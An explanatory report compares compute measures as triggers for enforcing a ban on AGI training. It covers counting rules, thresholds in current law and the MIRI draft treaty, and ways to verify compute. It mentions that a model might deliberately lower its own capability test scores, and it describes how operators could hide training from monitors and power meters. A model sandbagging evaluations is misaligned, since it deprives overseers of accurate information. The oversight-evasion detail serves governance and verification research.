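# Which measure of computing power should trigger enforcement against AGI development?

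## What must a compute trigger do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Some researchers want governments to stop anyone from building it, because they expect it to speed up AI research and so lead to superintelligence, a system that outdoes people at every cognitive task and that nobody yet knows how to control. Such a ban needs a limit that inspectors can check. Proposals usually set the limit in computing power, or "compute", because training a leading AI system takes thousands of costly, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out such a ban as a full draft treaty. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and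 China would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute, register the chips capable of it, and act against violators.

A trigger is the measured value at which a monitor must act, whether by inspecting, halting or punishing. Several measures of compute can provide a trigger, and they are not interchangeable.

### Chips, operations and time

A present-day AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Pre-training uses a very large dataset, and post-training then refines the result. Scher and colleagues count any computation that optimises a model's parameters as a training run, including post-training. Inference means using the finished model. A user enters a question and the computer returns an output without changing the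 parameters.

Both kinds of work run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. NVIDIA's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. Developers connect many chips into a cluster to run a single job. How well the chips work together depends partly on interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data they can exchange per second.

FLOP and FLOP/s look almost alike but measure different things. FLOP, for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic steps and gives the total size of a training run. FLOP/s is the number of steps a chip or cluster can perform each second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has covered and its speed. Many authors write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single NVIDIA A100, an older chip with a peak rate of 312 trillion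 operations per second. A week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Real jobs fall short of the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. With it, one identity links the size of a run to the equipment behind it:

> total operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s calculating with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a peak rate of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the group reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days.

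A run can reach the same size with fewer chips if it lasts longer. A cap on a cluster's speed therefore limits the size of a run only if something also limits how long the run can last. The MIRI draft applies this by capping clusters outside monitored sites at 16 H100s, so that a forbidden run on them would take impractically long.

Because chips differ, rule-writers need a common unit for speed. The H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (Scher and colleagues use 989). Total Processing Performance (TPP) also accounts for the bit length of the numbers a chip handles. It equals the chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length, so an H100's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The formal definition counts "multiply-accumulate" steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Each step counts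 as two operations, so TPP = 2 × trillions of steps per second × bit length. An H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is nearly the same in either format.

### Five candidate measures

| Measure | Unit | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | FLOP | a training run |
| Effective compute | FLOP, adjusted to the algorithms of a reference year | a training run |
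| Cluster capacity | FLOP/s, H100-equivalents or TPP | equipment |
| Number of chips | a count | equipment |
| Interconnect bandwidth | gigabits per second | equipment |

Effective compute adjusts a run's operation count for better methods, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If today's methods need a third of the operations that the reference year's methods needed, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

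Training operations accumulate during a run, so somebody must know what the chips are doing to count them, though a developer can estimate the total beforehand from the plan. Capacity, chip numbers and bandwidth are properties of the equipment and stay the same when the chips are idle, so an inspector can establish them before any training starts. The drawback of a trigger based on equipment is that equipment has many uses. Heim and Koessler point out that a rule on cluster capacity applies to the mere possession of hardware, which may be used to train a model or to run one, and Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters their definition would cover.

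Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compared several of these quantities as triggers for a worldwide pause. They judged FLOP and FLOP/s clear and consistent enough to serve as the main trigger. They found interconnect bandwidth and chip memory speed, which help determine how much of its peak rate a cluster can use, too complex and variable for that role and would keep them for secondary checks.

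### Why not test for capability instead?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new system will be able to do. In a post on the forum LessWrong explaining the draft's numbers, MIRI's governance team adds that by the time capabilities are known, after training, "it might be too late".

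Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the fullest explanation of why enforcement after training would come too late. A trained model is a computer file, and the largest openly available ones take up about one terabyte. Anyone can copy a file, so a government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copy remained. Barnett also estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip), while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Once a model has been trained, monitors therefore have to watch every small cluster that could run it, rather than just the big clusters that could train one. Barnett extends the argument to models that are harmless in themselves but good enough at AI research to help build a dangerous successor.

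Capability tests have other weaknesses. According to Heim and Koessler, testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, slightly rewording a question can change the result, and a developer or even the model itself might deliberately lower the score. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests cover only dangers somebody has already thought of.

Testing is still useful, and it can begin before a run is over. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could ask for intermediate versions of a model during any monitored run and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. But they can do that only for runs they know about, so something else must first alert them to the run. The argument from timing also assumes that nobody could contain a finished model. If states could verifiably lock one up or destroy it, a test after training would be an acceptable trigger, and a more accurate one than compute.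 Compute's advantage is that it can be measured early enough to act on. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk, because the two are connected by a chain of three imperfect correlations: compute with the model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk.

### Paperwork or a shutdown

Compute triggers already exist in law, in a mild form. Under US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, no longer in force, companies planning a training run above a set number of operations had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds a lower threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the trigger catches a harmless model, the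 developer loses only the time and money spent on forms, tests and legal advice.

Heim and Koessler think compute should play about this role. In general, they argue, a crude proxy should trigger light, provisional duties, and burdensome, definitive ones should wait for better evidence. Compute would then act as a first filter, and closer examination would determine what happens to the models it catches.

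An enforcement trigger has much more serious consequences. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would assume that anyone who trains above the limit without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. They would respond first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could go on to other means of disrupting or impeding the project, wording broad enough to cover sabotage or a military strike. Exceeding the limit would start this process but need not by itself lead to force, because the draft also provides for challenge inspections and a procedure for settling disputes.

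A little algebra shows what changes. Let p be the probability that a project over the line is really dangerous, F the cost of acting against a harmless one, and M the cost of letting a dangerous one go ahead. If action would stop the project, acting is worth it when

> p × M > (1 − p) × F

Almost any p justifies a request for documents, because F is close to zero. Closing a data centre has a large F, so justifying it takes either good evidence or an enormous M.

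MIRI thinks M is enormous. Its team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case for a low limit on private chip ownership. It argues that "Erring too high means everyone dies," while a limit set too low hampers a few people with interesting projects.

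For anyone who accepts the premise about superintelligence, this is a good reason to set the limit low. It is a weaker reason to use force, because it assumes that a false alarm would only inconvenience a few people, whereas a mistaken attack on another state's data centre could start a war. A low limit also catches more harmless projects, which lowers p. The same compute reading might therefore justify an inspection but fall far short of justifying a strike.

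### Three tests

The measure behind an enforcement trigger has to pass three tests.

A monitor must be able to determine the value of the measure before the dangerous system exists, without relying on the developer's word. This rules out any measure that only the developer can calculate, or that nobody can calculate until training has finished.

A compute trigger must be hard to game, meaning that a developer should be able to keep the measured value low only by accepting a weaker system. Heim and Koessler say training compute has this property, since with given methods, fewer operations generally produce a less capable model. They do not count better algorithms as circumvention, because these come from the ordinary progress of research. That distinction is reasonable for a company's reporting duties, but it matters much less for a ban, because a dangerous model below the threshold is equally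 dangerous whether or not its developer meant to evade the rule.

A compute trigger must also be tied to dangerous capability, so that most of what exceeds the threshold warrants enforcement and very little below it does.

These tests condense a longer list by Heim and Koessler, who also value compute because it rises with a developer's budget and so spares small firms. In a ban, that concern narrows to keeping hobbyists from crossing the line by accident. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre similarly asks that definitions of prohibited development be as crisp as possible and that their verification and enforcement be practical.

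The tests conflict. Effective compute should track capability more closely than a raw count of operations does, but calculating it requires measuring the finished model's performance. An inspector can count chips before any training starts, but can infer little from the count about what sort of model will result.

### When the monitor is a machine

Several authors have imagined using an AI to monitor AI development. Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) proposed a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would delay or prevent the arrival of superintelligence. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* objected that such a nanny would itself be superintelligent and hard to control, and suggested a narrow "AI Police" instead. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines, as one possible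 future, a superhuman AI that is given the task of setting up a global monitoring regime against misaligned systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, hardware that automatically shuts down a large cluster when it exceeds a threshold.

Automation makes the first test stricter. A program must be able to compute the value from sensor data and records, with no step that requires judgement. For the identity, it can take the number of chips from an inventory, the peak rate from a specification sheet and the time from a clock. If utilisation is unknown, the program can assume 100 per cent, which gives an upper limit on the operations performed.

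Other parts of a workable rule are harder to reduce to a number. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which depends on the designer's intent, and they concede that no clear line separates these chips from other advanced ones. They therefore rely on a cluster's total capacity, regardless of chip type. But their definition of a cluster also includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together". An inspector can look at a building and judge whether its chips fit that description, but a program needs a figure for the traffic between machines and a threshold above which they count as one cluster.

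An inspector can also doubt a reading. If a registry lists the same chips twice, an inspector may notice that the building could not hold them all. A program without that check would accept the doubled capacity and start the prescribed response.

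## How are training operations counted?

Developers estimate the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, either from the model's design or from the hours the chips ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act but do not bind developers, accept both methods. If done properly, the two estimates should agree. Neither method determines which operations count as part of the run, and rules differ on this.

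### Counting from the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the chips first run the calculation forwards through the model to get a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The chips then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Hence the usual formula:

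> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its total is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

A developer knows both numbers from the training plan, so it can use the formula before a run begins. The formula is an approximation for the standard design of language model. It leaves out the arithmetic that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, and this arithmetic grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends a more detailed formula if developers come to train mostly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens. The factor of six falls to four for any parameters that the developer freezes,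 because the chips then skip part of the backward calculation.

The word "parameters" is easier to misinterpret. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of subnetworks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters. Only these require arithmetic, so Erben and colleagues use active parameters in the formula. The Commission's version uses total parameters, but only for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. For other designs, the Commission has a more general rule, the number of passes through the model times the operations in one pass, which also depends on the active parameters.

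### DeepSeek-V3, counted both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about one of its models to show how much this matters. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the count is:

> 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

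Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times the correct figure. The correct figure is a third of the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold, but the mistaken one exceeds it and would trigger the presumption of systemic risk and the duties that follow.

Chip-hours provide a check. DeepSeek spent 2.664 million chip-hours on pre-training, using H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, gives the H800 a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At full speed, those hours would have produced:

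> 2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations, the chips must have averaged about 35 per cent of their peak speed. That is believable, since Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Counting all 671 billion parameters would mean the chips ran at more than six times their peak speed, so anyone who knew the chip-hours could have caught the mistake.

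However, the 35 per cent is derived from the count it is supposed to check. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to assume a utilisation, and the usual range gives anything from 1.9 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^24 operations. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its hardware-based examples. For DeepSeek-V3, that would give 4.7 × 10^24 operations, 44 per cent more than the count from the model. Developers can be more accurate because they can measure utilisation. They usually do this by comparing the tokens they process per second with the most their chips could process for that model, so even the hardware method depends on knowledge of the model's design.

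The Commission lets developers use any method to estimate operations, provided they document their assumptions and the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This hardly matters when the consequence is a notification. If the consequence were a shutdown, the rule would also have to specify who bears the error, for example by requiring developers to stay below the limit even at the top of their margin.

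A count from the hardware includes everything the chips did, so it works even for unusual training methods that nobody has a formula for. For the same reason, it cannot separate the operations a rule covers from those it excludes. It also misses work done on other people's chips, such as when a developer pays for the outputs of a model that another company runs.

### Does an 8-bit operation count in full?

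DeepSeek did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The H800's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, like the H100's, is about twice its 16-bit peak. Utilisation was only about 17 per cent when measured against the 8-bit peak. The count from the model is still 3.3 × 10^24, because the formula does not depend on the length of the numbers.

An upper limit based on chip-hours changes with the number format. DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At 100 per cent utilisation, that comes to 9.9 × 10^24 operations with the 16-bit peak, just below the EU's threshold, or 2 × 10^25 with the 8-bit peak, twice the threshold. When the format is uncertain, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, accepting that this may overstate the total.

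Rule-writers also have to decide whether operations on low-precision numbers should count for less. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a law on the largest AI models, does the same. It applies to "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the count by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

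MIRI's draft treaty has the strictest rule. Scher and colleagues count either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. They give no conversion formula, but if conversion is proportional to bit length, as in Total Processing Performance, a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation still counts as one. A run of 1.8 × 10^24 8-bit operations would then exceed the draft's limit of 10^24, even though it is equivalent to only 0.9 × 10^24 16-bit operations.

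There is good reason not to discount operations on shorter numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Capability seems to depend much more on the number of operations than on the length of the numbers, so a discount would let developers build stronger models under the same limit. For the same reason, the finding doesn't support counting a 32-bit operation twice, though doing so should affect few developers, since most prefer shorter formats for their speed.

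Extremely short number formats are a harder case. Some experimental models use about one bit per parameter and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the factor of six in the formula to as little as 0.16. They get this number by dividing six by a ratio of energy use, but using less energy does not mean performing fewer operations. If every operation counts equally, the total for such a model should be reduced only by the number of operations its design avoids.

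### Which operations belong to the total?

DeepSeek-V3 took 2,664,000 chip-hours to pre-train, 119,000 to extend the length of text it can handle, and 5,000 to post-train. With proportions like these, it makes little difference whether a rule counts the later stages. Heim and Koessler recommended counting the large pre-training run and leaving out later fine-tuning.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how post-training for reasoning has grown much faster than pre-training. An operation also adds more capability in some stages of training than in others, as Epoch AI points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A count limited to pre-training would therefore miss more and more of what makes a model capable.

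The EU, California and MIRI all count post-training. California's SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original run. For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission counts, as a general rule, everything that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. MIRI's Article II covers any process that optimises a model's parameters.

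In reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, called rollouts. A program or another model grades them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Producing a rollout is the same computation as inference, about two operations per active parameter for each token.

Suppose the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 generates 2 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on the best tenth of them. Generating the rollouts takes 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12, or about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Training on the selected tenth takes 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11, or about 4.4 × 10^22. The developer exceeds MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 if the rollouts count, but uses less than half of it if they do not.

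None of the three definitions mentions rollouts by name. The Commission's rule on synthetic data probably covers them, because it counts the operations used to generate non-public training data, even for samples the developer discards. SB 53 and Article II are worded broadly enough to include rollouts, and Article II lists "iterative self-play", which consists largely of rollouts. A treaty that sets a separate limit on post-training should still state explicitly whether they count. Chip-hours are also a poor guide to the number of operations in reinforcement learning, since Epoch AI assumes utilisation of only 5 to 20 per cent for it, against 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training.

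**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this text unless the text is publicly accessible, in which case developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data altogether, because a developer can reuse the same dataset for many models and an auditor can hardly work out which model wrote it. They acknowledge, however, that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

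A related technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The Commission does not count the operations used to train the stronger model. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series, so under the Commission's rule that model's training would not add to DeepSeek-V3's total. By contrast, the original text of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the largest models, also covered any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, but legislators later removed this provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

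**Failed runs and experiments.** The Commission excludes operations that improve a model only through what people learned from them, such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. It also excludes safety tests. Erben and colleagues agree that abandoned branches of development should not count. According to the title of Epoch AI's article on R&D spending, final training runs account for less than half of developers' spending on R&D compute, so these exclusions are large. DeepSeek's published hours also omit its earlier research and trial runs.

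A law about finished models can reasonably leave out failed runs, because they contributed nothing to the product. Leaving them out makes less sense in a ban, because nobody knows during a run whether the developer will keep the result, and an experiment could produce a dangerous system. Under MIRI's Article II, a run counts whether or not anyone uses the result. The article also lists large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings to see which works best.

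### When do two runs make one?

A limit on the size of a training run needs a good rule for deciding where a run begins and ends. The European Commission adds up operations by model. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing parameters, the Commission counts the operations that produced those models or parameters toward the new model's total.

A developer might train a base model using 8 × 10^24 operations, then make two specialised versions using another 1.5 × 10^24 each. Each version's total is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. If the developer then averages the two versions' parameters into a single model, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add both specialisations. The merged model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Counting the base twice would give 1.9 × 10^25, more operations than the chips actually performed.

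Erben and colleagues make an exception when a developer assembles existing models into a mixture of experts. Ten models of 10^25 operations each could count as 10^26 or as 10^25. They recommend counting only the largest component, because the combination mostly pools abilities that the parts already have. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide operations, and that regulators might then have to add up all the parts. For a ban, the full sum is the safer starting point, because nobody has to judge beforehand whether the combination will have new abilities.

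California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though the model's own total includes the original run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The Commission also has a separate compute threshold for companies that modify other developers' models.

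MIRI's draft distinguishes pre-training from post-training. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 operations. This makes it possible to update the many existing models that already exceed 10^24 operations, since a cumulative count would forbid even a minor update to them.

Whether a developer exceeds the limit can then depend on where pre-training ends. Scher and colleagues place the boundary at the first "task- or domain-specific adaptation". DeepSeek spent 119,000 chip-hours training on longer texts, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming the same utilisation as in the main run. These operations would exceed the post-training limit on their own, but add less than 5 per cent to the total if counted as pre-training. DeepSeek's report describes this stage under pre-training, though the company carried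 it out after the main run, and a lawyer could argue for either classification. Article II also leaves open whether several post-training runs on the same model add up. California's approach would settle this by adding the operations from every later modification by the developer to the original total.

### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What crossing it triggers | Status |
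|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | As above; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
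| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety protocols from large developers | Amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notification and sharing of safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
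| MIRI draft, Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring of the run | Proposal only |
| MIRI draft, Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Prohibition of the post-training run | Proposal only |
| MIRI draft, Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Prohibition of the run | Proposal only |

In the EU's rules, the 10^23 figure is an indication that a model is general-purpose, not a firm boundary. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however many operations its training took.

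New York's law has changed the most. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the original, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The amended law drops the cost test and instead covers developers with annual revenues above $500 million, Cooley explains. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies above the same revenue. A ban could not use a revenue threshold, because a dangerous training run would be no safer if a small company ran it.

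MIRI repeated its three thresholds unchanged in its May 2026 *Summary* of the draft treaty, which puts the number of models above 10^25 operations in 2025 at about 30. Erben and colleagues considered 10^25 too low for the EU's purposes and recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models instead of older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise legislators on redefining which models and developers SB 53 covers, according to a California Legislature analysis of the law.

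Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations across all three stages. That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the threshold in the two state laws, but more than three times the amount at which MIRI would prohibit a training run.

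## Can a monitor check how much training has been done?

The thresholds in force today rely on figures that developers supply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to establish that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

A monitor outside a building has to infer how many arithmetic operations were done inside, because no outside instrument can count them. It can use the electricity, heat and data that cross the walls, as well as records and what people inside report.

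### What outsiders can work out

Estimates made from public data give some idea of how hard it is to check how much training has been done. When Scher and colleagues plotted well-known models against their thresholds in November 2025, only some of the models had enough public data for a confident estimate. Their two near-frontier examples of such models are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download both models and see how many parameters they have.

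The chart predates the closed models of 2026, so it is not evidence about them. But both ways of counting operations depend on details of the training run, and if the developer of a closed model publishes none, an outsider can only guess. These estimates are also usually made after a model is released, which is too late to enforce a ban.

### An account of every chip-hour

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split the problem in two. A monitor must verify that declared work was what the operator claims, and that no undeclared work took place, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Inside a known data centre, the check has three steps:

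1. The operator declares the planned run, including the model, the amount of data, the chips and the dates. The monitor calculates the expected operations from this.
2. The monitor establishes which chips the building holds and how many hours they were available.
3. The operator provides evidence that the chips spent those hours on the declared work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting". The operator tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The monitor can assume that the chips spent every unexplained hour training at full speed, so it doesn't have to measure any operations.

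Over 30 days of monitoring, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations per hour.

| Limit on a run, in operations | Chip-hours needed at full speed | Share of the site's month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2,800 | 0.04% |
| 10^24 | 281,000 | 3.9% |
| 10^25 | 2.8 million | 39% |
| 10^26 | 28 million | More than the site has |

The operator would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month to rule out a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24. The site couldn't reach California's limit of 10^26 in a month even if nobody checked anything. A low limit therefore requires almost complete records, and larger sites need even more complete ones. The shares in the table halve if the chips might be using 8-bit arithmetic.

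An operator could keep the unexplained remainder small by overstating how long the declared work took. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best utilisation a given job can reach on a given cluster, but they list this as an unsolved research problem.

Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records, because they log chip types, chip-hours and network use for billing. Ansari rates this source as deployable now. The records don't cover chips that a developer runs on its own premises, and no provider can see what a customer does with another provider.

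### Was the declared work the real work?

An auditor can test a developer's declaration of how much training it did by repeating part of the training. In a typical scheme, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and compares the result with the developer's saved copy.

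A sample is enough. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 checks would detect the misreporting with 96 per cent confidence, however many records there are. In the example above, a run at MIRI's limit would take up 3.9 per cent of the month. If the operator hid the run by falsifying 3.9 per cent of the records, 81 checks would give the same confidence.

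Each check is hard to carry out. The model and its data are secret, so the auditor has to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Chips do not always produce the same numbers when they repeat a computation, so the auditor must allow for some mismatch, which a dishonest operator can exploit. Detecting code and data designed to pass such a test is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

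A monitor could also check network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing devices on every data line between a site and the outside world. Each device would calculate hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change, and send only these to the monitor. The monitor could later demand the data behind any hash and compare them with the declared work. The design builds on what Harack and colleagues (2025) called "digital perimeters". Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

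Their device is meant for sites that serve models to customers. It would not directly prevent secret training, but it would make it hard to get the results out of the building. That is valuable, though a ban also has to deal with a dangerous model that stays inside, where its owner can still use it. Devices on the lines between chips would monitor the computation itself, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a way to use the intercepted data to show that a cluster ran only what its operator claimed.

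### What a power meter can and cannot reveal

Every operation uses energy, so a site's electricity use limits how many operations it can perform. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is if the meter is perfect and the operator is trying to hide work.

The main obstacle is that some operations use far more energy than others. On an NVIDIA A100, the team measured about 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the arithmetic that used the least energy and 19.5 for the arithmetic that used the most. The same energy reading could therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

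They call the remaining uncertainty β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Hidden work needs both energy that the monitor would attribute to something else and free time on the chips, so β is the smaller of two limits:

> β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and ((1 − h) × γ)

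Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, s × h is the uncertainty about how much energy that work uses, and b is the uncertainty about idle power. Both uncertainties are relative to the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation possible. γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work. More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect but leaves less time to run it.

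From the team's measurements, s is about 2.1, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. In the worst case, when declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity, β is 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work larger than the machine's full capacity in the declared format. This assumes that the operator achieves every favourable extreme at once, which may be impossible, but a schedule the team constructed hid at least 0.41 of that capacity.

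β falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include letting a monitor re-run the declared work under known conditions. If that figure held for the 10,000 H100s in the example, the uncertainty over a month would be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, still more than MIRI allows for a whole run. It may not hold, because the measurements come from individual A100s and from the chips' own energy counters. Even so, a power meter looks much more useful for checking the accounts than for replacing them.

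### Training or serving?

A monitor can more easily tell whether a chip is training than how much training it has done. When a training chip updates a model's parameters, its power draw dips briefly. Chips that serve a finished model make no such updates. In a large cluster, the chips also compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw pulses.

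Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested detectors that use nine readings NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables, so the readings never passed through the operator's software. Both teams trained their detectors on labelled examples of training and other work.

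*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe, but fitted the detector only to recordings of permitted work. The detector flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to anticipate how training might be disguised. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the pulse in the power supplied to a whole building. It used simulated data because companies don't share such measurements.

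| Test | Hardware | Ordinary conditions | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; wrongly flagged 3% of other work | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Found at least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Found all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
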